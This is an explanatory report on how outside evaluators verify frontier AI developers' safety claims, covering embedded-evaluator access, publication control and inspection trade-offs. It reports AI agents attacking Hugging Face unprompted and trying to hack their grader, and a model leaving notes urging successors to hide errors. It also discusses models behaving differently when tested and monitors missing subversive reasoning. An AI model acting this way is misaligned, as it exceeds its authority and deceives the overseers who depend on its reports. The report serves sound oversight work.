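# Verifying sensitive work inside AI laboratories when the parties do not trust each other

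## Why checking secret work is difficult

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), verification means demonstrating to one party that another is complying with rules both have agreed on. This definition comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, which adds that an ideal scheme would protect both parties' most important secrets. The party making a claim about its own conduct is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. The prover is usually a developer, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

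Anyone can test a developer's claims about a product on sale by buying it and trying it. Claims about sensitive operations are harder to check. These claims cover how the developer trains its models, what it lets them do inside the company, how it protects them from theft and what it did after an accident. The evidence is on the developer's own machines and in the memories of its staff, and much of it would be very valuable to a competitor.

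People often use "verification" loosely to mean transparency, in which a developer publishes information about itself. According to The Decoder, Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that transparency is no longer enough and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Readers of a published safety policy can learn what a company says it does, but not whether its staff follow the policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi alleges that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the Californian law while keeping a different one "for real".

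The other practice is evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. The result holds for the conditions of the test, and Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to conclude much beyond them. Verification addresses different questions, such as whether the tested model is the one customers now use and whether the safeguards that performed well in the test were switched on afterwards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei describing this as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. An evaluation can provide evidence for such a check but cannot replace it.

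### Who checks whom, and what each side fears

In 2026, the distrust that drew most attention was between developers and outside evaluators, which are usually small nonprofits or consultancies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Evaluators may also work for competitors, which is why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Evaluators fear lending their name to a check that the developer has made ineffective. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR also reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for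 dangerous biological knowledge, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and got four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which 20 or more are often necessary.

Between a developer and a government, by contrast, the government has more power. It fears learning of a danger too late, while the developer fears that officials could use what they learn to stop a release or to open or widen an investigation. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress suggests how a developer would like to settle this. The government would learn a good deal, but few officials could act on it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of a listed kind to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Only that department could then act, by asking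 a federal judge to halt the model.

Governments and evaluators also have secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. If the party being checked knows the test in advance, it can also train its model to pass while defeating the purpose of the rule.

Rival developers seldom inspect each other, but each has a stake in the other's honesty. A company can tolerate a safety rule that delays it by three months if its competitors are delayed as long, but a competitor that secretly breaks the rule gains a three-month lead. Yet companies are less willing to show their training methods to competitors than to anyone else. Direct dealings also carry legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell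 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Rivals therefore need a go-between that both trust.

Rival states face the same difficulty with higher stakes. A country may refuse to restrain its own companies until it can see others restraining theirs. Harack writes that states fear others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. A treaty partner would also want proof that civilian computing is not secretly being used for military purposes. Even proposing restraint can arouse suspicion. When Amodei called for slower development, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

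### False evidence and missing evidence

A prover's claim can fail because the evidence it presents is false. A developer might hand over an edited log, or let evaluators test a more cautious model than the one its customers get. A claim can also fail because the evidence is incomplete. Every log may be genuine, but the training run that broke the rules may have taken place on machines the logs don't cover.

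A verifier needs some way to tie a piece of evidence to its origin to detect falsification, and it needs to know about all the machines, models and incidents to detect omission. Omission is usually harder to catch because a genuine document doesn't show that another is missing. Iraq continued to conceal parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War of 1991. The concealment came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

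A developer may have excellent reasons for keeping customer data or legal advice from evaluators, but the verifier still cannot distinguish a legitimate refusal from one meant to hide wrongdoing.

### The trade-off between detection and exposure

The obvious way to make secret work easier to check is to give inspectors more access. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states rarely allow this. Two states that agree to limit their weapons save the cost of an arms race, and either could dispel the other's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why such agreements are rare.

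Their model has a state A, which monitors, and a state B, which could arm. In each round A either takes a costly step against B (war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own), which ends the game, or offers B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If it accepts, it can still invest in arms secretly, at a cost k and with a chance λ that the effort succeeds in that round. A detects the investment with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. B has reason to keep the bargain when

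δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the largest reward that A can offer for compliance, and the bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear (λ) or because A detects the effort before it succeeds (τ(1 − λ)). The right side is B's temptation to cheat. W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapons, and V is what it gets as punishment. The gain is W minus V, weighted by the chance of success, less the cost k. The factor δ discounts the future. For a given temptation, there is a lowest value of τ at which B will comply, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

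Access also creates a security risk, because inspectors may include spies, who can recruit sources or note which buildings to bomb. As τ rises, A's prospects in a conflict may improve until A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the agreement. B foresees this and refuses to allow that much access. The security requirement is the highest safe value of τ. An agreement that rests on inspection is possible only if the minimum τ that inspection requires is below this limit. Where inspection reveals nothing of military use, the model always yields an agreement, even with imperfect monitoring.

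Inspections can fail when one side needs more access to be reassured than the other will allow, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow the regime. The inspections it did allow could not reassure anyone, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

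In this account, the gap between floor and ceiling depends on how easily the forbidden activity can pass for a permitted one and on what other secrets are kept in the same place. Both factors look unfavourable for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that, without special tools, a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. On the second factor, a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks.

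The comparison with states has limits. An evaluator poses no military threat, and the harm a developer fears is a leak to a competitor. A developer can also bind an evaluator by contract and sue over a breach, so it can safely give the evaluator more access. No court could enforce such a contract between two rival states. Harack thinks technology can ease the trade-off for both companies and states by letting a prover run agreed code on its private data and reveal only the result. But he doubts that today's commercial hardware would withstand a determined attack by a great power.

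### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what narrower access costs the verifier. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of a violation at 20% before inspection, and suppose that inspection wrongly raises an alarm over 5% of compliant developers. If inspection catches 70% of violations, then after a clean report

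P(violation | clean report) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7%

If inspection catches only 30%, the figure is 0.14 / 0.90, or about 16%. Per thousand inspections:

| | Inspection catches 70% | Inspection catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Violators with a clean report | 60 | 140 |
| Compliant developers with a clean report | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of a violation after a clean report | about 7% | about 16% |
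| Chance of a violation after an alarm | about 78% | 60% |

Both inspections end in the same clean report, but the thorough one cuts the verifier's doubt by nearly two thirds and the narrow one barely reduces it.

Omission alone can produce the drop from 70% to 30%. Suppose an inspector catches 70% of violations in the places she is allowed to inspect, but is barred from the places where four in seven violations would occur. Her overall detection rate falls to 30%, though she is just as skilled and nobody has shown her anything false. A prover that knows which places are closed to her can move violations there, which lowers the rate further.

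In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse the innocent. The bottom row of the table accounts for false alarms. Two in five alarms from the narrow inspection would be against compliant developers, so even a prover with nothing to hide has a reason to fear a weak inspection.

When a check is unlikely to detect violations, a clean report provides almost no evidence of compliance. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, largely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because they knew Iraq was skilled at concealment.

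### From the July incident to the White House Accord

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident.

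Amodei published that essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for it, the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposed that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify safety commitments and report incidents. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, compared it to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter asking that such evaluators be "meaningfully independent" of the companies, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports.

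On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors; her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter rule.

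No binding federal rule had followed by early December. The Accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, has been before the House since July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any effort by Congress would take, and they think the states may move faster.

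Crowell & Moring lists safety audits in Illinois among recent state requirements, along with new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. A few weeks earlier, NPR reported that no law yet mandated third-party evaluation. The two reports are consistent only if an audit of a company's safety practices counts as less than an outside test of its models. NPR also reported that the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

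Outsiders therefore still have to take the companies' word that they are keeping their September pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and called for legislation with five requirements, one of which would be having such evaluators. thezvi replied in December that the developers were already giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to hide.

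## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and uses its internal systems. Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its public release and had to judge it from its answers. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), gives three reasons why such testing misses much of the danger. A developer's staff use a model long before customers do, and it could cause harm inside the company during that time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

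Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo now does embedded work itself, so it gains if developers accept this argument. Even so, questioning a finished model, however cleverly, won't show whether the company's monitors were working six months earlier.

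### Four arrangements compared

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research into the company. According to the magazine Mother Jones, they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses.

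Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff now have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the broadcaster CNA. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| | People | Time | Systems and records | Contact with staff | Main limits |
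|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3, from METR and Redwood | 6 days on site, over three visits | Material on the incident | An OpenAI researcher as technical contact | One incident; OpenAI controlled the number of days |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | 2, from METR and Redwood | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Escort on site; devices stayed on the premises |
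| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Announced 15 October, continuing | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Four agreements at OpenAI | 6 from Apollo, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire | 4 months for Apollo, 6 weeks for Transluce | Selected models, data and monitoring records, different for each evaluator | Employees OpenAI has approved | Agreed subjects and models; OpenAI can refuse further requests |

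### Who controls each step

Both companies choose their own embedded evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individuals involved. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some such check is needed before outsiders get access to unreleased models.

But a developer can bias the result even if it chooses good evaluators. It can invite people whose expertise lies where its own work is strongest, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI doesn't appear to have sought lenient evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but calls the four organisations good picks. The company's influence is easier to see in the subjects of the first assessments, which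 focus on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Even if all four reports found no problems, they would reveal little about how well OpenAI protects its models from theft.

The two sides then agree what the evaluator will test. OpenAI had published its preferences in September, as four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Among other things, it wanted time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). For METR's alignment assessment, OpenAI selected its largest training run so far that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can follow surprising leads there, but not into other runs. A developer that knew of trouble in a smaller run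 could therefore offer the largest one without lying. This kind of bias would be hard to spot because the largest run is also the natural one to study.

The agreed dates also limited the July pilot, which covered the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system while the researchers examined it. OpenAI later told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published in October.

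The developer also issues the evaluators' computers. During the pilot, the two researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such rules guard against leaks to rivals, but they reduce the evaluators' privacy. Whoever administers a laptop can usually see which files its user opens, so a developer could learn what the evaluators suspect before they are ready to ask about it. An escort can likewise overhear conversations in the corridor.

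The largest difference between the two companies is how they give evaluators access to their systems and records. Anthropic gives METR broad access with stated exclusions, while OpenAI gives evaluators a list of what they may see and requires them to ask for anything else. Apollo's long list includes relevant code and datasets, the rewards and written reasoning from reinforcement learning runs, and the chance to query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

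Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem). Its staff can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, but it cannot request a document that it does not suspect exists.

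Anthropic's exclusions can also hide relevant information. Apollo's method, for example, depends on a model's reasoning staying readable. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture may find it harder to rule out that the model does some of its reasoning in a form no monitor can read.

Interviews can reveal what the evaluators didn't know to ask for. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't use this route to report a problem quietly. The approved employees may be frank, but they know their employer chose them,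 and a colleague with doubts may not be among them.

Evaluators rely on the developer for models, computing power and time. OpenAI pays for the computing in Transluce's pilot and allows it to use some of its own tools. In October METR proposed that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. With these, an evaluator can rebuild the situation in which a model misbehaved and change one thing at a time to find the cause, rather than guess at it from transcripts. Limited time and computing power also favour the developer, because a shorter search finds fewer problems.

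### Testing a claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around claims. The developer states something about its models that must be true for its work to be safe, and the evaluator looks for evidence that would disprove it. Apollo describes this design as a minimal starting point, drawn partly from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what the developer does next.

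Apollo's pilot at OpenAI concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means by which its developers align and control it or its successors. OpenAI has reported something close to this. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

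1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
4. Subversive reasoning would be detected.

Each claim needs different evidence. To check the first, an evaluator must look at how the model changed during training. Apollo Research calls this a training-run assessment. It can cover intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, training environments, reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. One environment that rewarded the model for tampering with its own grader would refute the claim.

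Evaluators can begin work on the second claim with only a finished model, but finding no bad behaviour is only as informative as the attempt to provoke it. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Evaluators therefore have to consider whether a model that behaves well has no tendency to subversion or has merely recognised the test.

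The third claim is the hardest to establish because it contains the word "never". If a fraction p of all internal sessions contains an attempt at subversion, an evaluator who reads n sessions chosen at random will miss every attempt with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. For example, six people working full-time for four months, or about 85 working days, would read 25,500 sessions if each read 50 a day. If they found no attempt, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 8,500, which would still allow nearly 120 attempts in a million sessions. This estimate also assumes that the readers recognise every attempt they see and that the developer's logs are complete.

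In practice, evaluators will search with automated monitors, so the evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. They can test a monitor by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many it catches. The wording of the fourth claim changed between October and November. In October Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning would be "detected", whereas OpenAI's announcement and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) use "detectable". The later claim is weaker because it could be true even if nobody had switched the monitor on. OpenAI says Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect covert behaviour, so the difference may have no practical effect, but the final report should make clear which version Apollo tested.

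Claim-based assessment helps when the parties distrust each other, because both can see in advance which evidence is relevant and the developer can keep the rest private. Readers also learn exactly what the evaluator confirmed. The weakness is that evaluators don't check claims that nobody thought to make. For example, hardly any list drawn up in June would have included the claim that a swarm of agents would not attack another company to learn how the swarm was being graded.

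### Is this employee-like access?

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Whether OpenAI has kept that promise depends partly on which employees are used for comparison. Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's October proposal refers to an employee studying similar questions. The September open letter, published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets the strictest standard, which is access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments.

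*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise vocabulary. It describes access by how far evaluators can see into a model, how much the developer tells them about it and how long they have. At access level 1, evaluators receive minimal information and have black-box access, meaning they send the model prompts and read its answers. Level 2 combines partial access to the model's workings with substantial information. Level 3 gives full access to its internals and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues designed the scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it is less useful for comparing access to staff, internal messages or incident records, the main subjects of the argument over OpenAI.

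Anthropic has its own three-tier scale for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio is in the first tier, so it is not embedded in the company in the way METR is. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

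Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not there to do one specific job.

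OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish best practices for the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

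The critics are right that the assessments are limited. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He is still glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them.

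The statement that no standards exist is true only of standards that the industry has accepted. Two months earlier, the open letter had set out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should have an unfiltered line to the company's board.
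- Developers should not be able to retaliate against them for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Neither company meets all five conditions. Anthropic's refusal to disclose its architecture goes beyond the exception in the last condition, because the architecture is its own secret and not a customer's. OpenAI has arguably done more on the second condition, with four organisations working on related questions, while Anthropic has given its fullest access to one. OpenAI has also provided some access to the board. If Transluce can't settle a dispute with its contact or with executives, it can go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may also approach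 the committee directly. The signatories of the letter backing these conditions include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would all benefit from them, but the letter at least gives outsiders something to compare contracts with.

A developer can reasonably argue for giving outside evaluators limited access at first. According to its published norms, Apollo Research itself follows the principle of least privilege, under which as few people as practical see sensitive information. A developer that applied this principle to evaluators would give them the access their task required and add more when they needed it. It should become clearer in early 2027 whether OpenAI is doing this or retreating from its promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to conduct a more complete assessment then, with broader and deeper access, but have not yet settled the details.

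### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace. The open letter's signatories would allow evaluators to be paid, but not in a way that depends on their findings. They also rule out ownership or control by an AI company and other significant business with the developer, and they want funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

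Goodfire's work for OpenAI shows why an evaluator's other business with a lab matters. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an organisation that helps to improve a training run is poorly placed to judge it impartially, so Goodfire's work is probably not a check on OpenAI in the way that METR's is.

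Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to test models adversarially at Anthropic and assess whether they behave as intended. Under the letter's conditions, its suitability would depend on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

Evaluators can guard against some conflicts of interest themselves. If Apollo considers someone to have a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating, it removes them from the evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the company's own protocols, which include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods. These rules address money and employment, but they can't remove an evaluator's dependence on access. A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to enter, and its reputation and donations may come to depend on having that permission.

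Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision fails here because METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation, while a bank can't replace inspectors it dislikes.

### What a small team can cover

Even a fully independent team needs time to read the documents it can access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that a team with employee-level access gets as many documents as an employee does, and that if it also designs its own tests, it will spend most of its capacity keeping up. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Krell's company works in security auditing and he bases his view on experience of other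 kinds of audit, but the Hugging Face investigation supports it.

The three investigators in that case had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often lacked key details. They were investigating a single incident that everyone knew had happened. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

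An evaluator that uses a model to find misconduct by similar models must know how often that model misses it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools for inspecting agents' records also need to be evaluated. The work is also becoming expensive. They report that testing a single agent on the ExploitBench benchmark has in several cases cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the test.

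A small team can use its time better if it chooses what to examine and doesn't tell the developer in advance. Staff who can't predict which records the team will open have a reason to keep all of them accurate, so the team doesn't have to read everything. Tax inspectors work in much the same way. METR's broad access at Anthropic makes such spot checks possible. They are harder under OpenAI's terms, because evaluators must negotiate for anything outside the agreed scope and so reveal where they want to look.

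### Other developers and the first results

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but they could meet its commitment to an external auditor or evaluator without giving anyone a company desk or laptop. The September letter also cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluation. Neither the Accord nor these posts set out terms of access like those published for METR at Anthropic.

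The most substantial result of deep access so far comes from METR's investigation, over several months, of how much Anthropic's own AI systems are accelerating its work. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The low end of that range would be only a modest change. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so access seems to have changed the evaluators' minds.

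The investigation also drew on evidence that outsiders lack. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's unreleased models undermines the argument that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old pace. Someone who plotted only the models on public sale could still make that argument. Anthropic had already said that its systems were speeding up its research, so METR's finding did not expose an embarrassing secret. Even so, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

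## What evaluators and governments are told, and what they may publish

Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a developer's monitor was off for a week. Her evidence is some logs and an engineer's informal remark. Before anyone outside the company reads her report, the developer may be able to block it, cut the logs from it or stop her from using the remark. How much readers can conclude from the published version depends on which of these powers the developer had, and on whether she may tell them that the developer used one.

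### The control the companies wanted

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

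Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to be able to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply directly contradicts the sources, and Anthropic's confirms their account for new evaluators.

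The companies justify editorial control by arguing that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. Reuters reports that the parties discussed two further precautions: having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. These precautions address the risk better than editorial control does, because an evaluator who has read the training code remembers it even if her report omits it. Editorial control prevents only leaks through publication, and cutting the secret itself is usually enough for that. But sometimes the secret is also the finding. If a particular training method teaches a model to conceal its reasoning, nobody can explain the risk properly without describing the method.

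By late November the companies had settled on different terms for different evaluators, which Reuters, The Straits Times, Transluce and Mowshowitz have set out or quoted:

| Evaluator | Needs approval to publish? | What the developer can remove | Can the evaluator comment on removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | Not among the rights announced for this tier |
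| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | No | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Both sides agreed on a broad summary only | Sensitive information | No |

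Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for dictating different terms to each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Because the terms differ, readers will have to check those of each report before comparing its findings with another's.

### Prior approval

Until recently, OpenAI normally required outside testers to get its approval before publishing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the testers' contracts, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential, along with any work the testers had done using it. The company said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cited reports by METR, Apollo and the security company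 Irregular that had been published after such a review. The contract's terms were also confidential, so until OpenAI published the excerpts, a tester would have needed permission to tell readers about the approval clause.

The earlier example of a clean report shows what approval can cost the reader. There, a clean report from an inspection that caught 70% of violations and wrongly accused 5% of compliant developers lowered her estimate of a violation from 20% to about 7%. Now suppose the developer gets half of all adverse findings struck out. A violator then ends up with a clean report with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, and a compliant developer with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975:

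P(violation | clean report) = (0.20 × 0.65) / (0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.975) = 0.13 / 0.91 ≈ 14%

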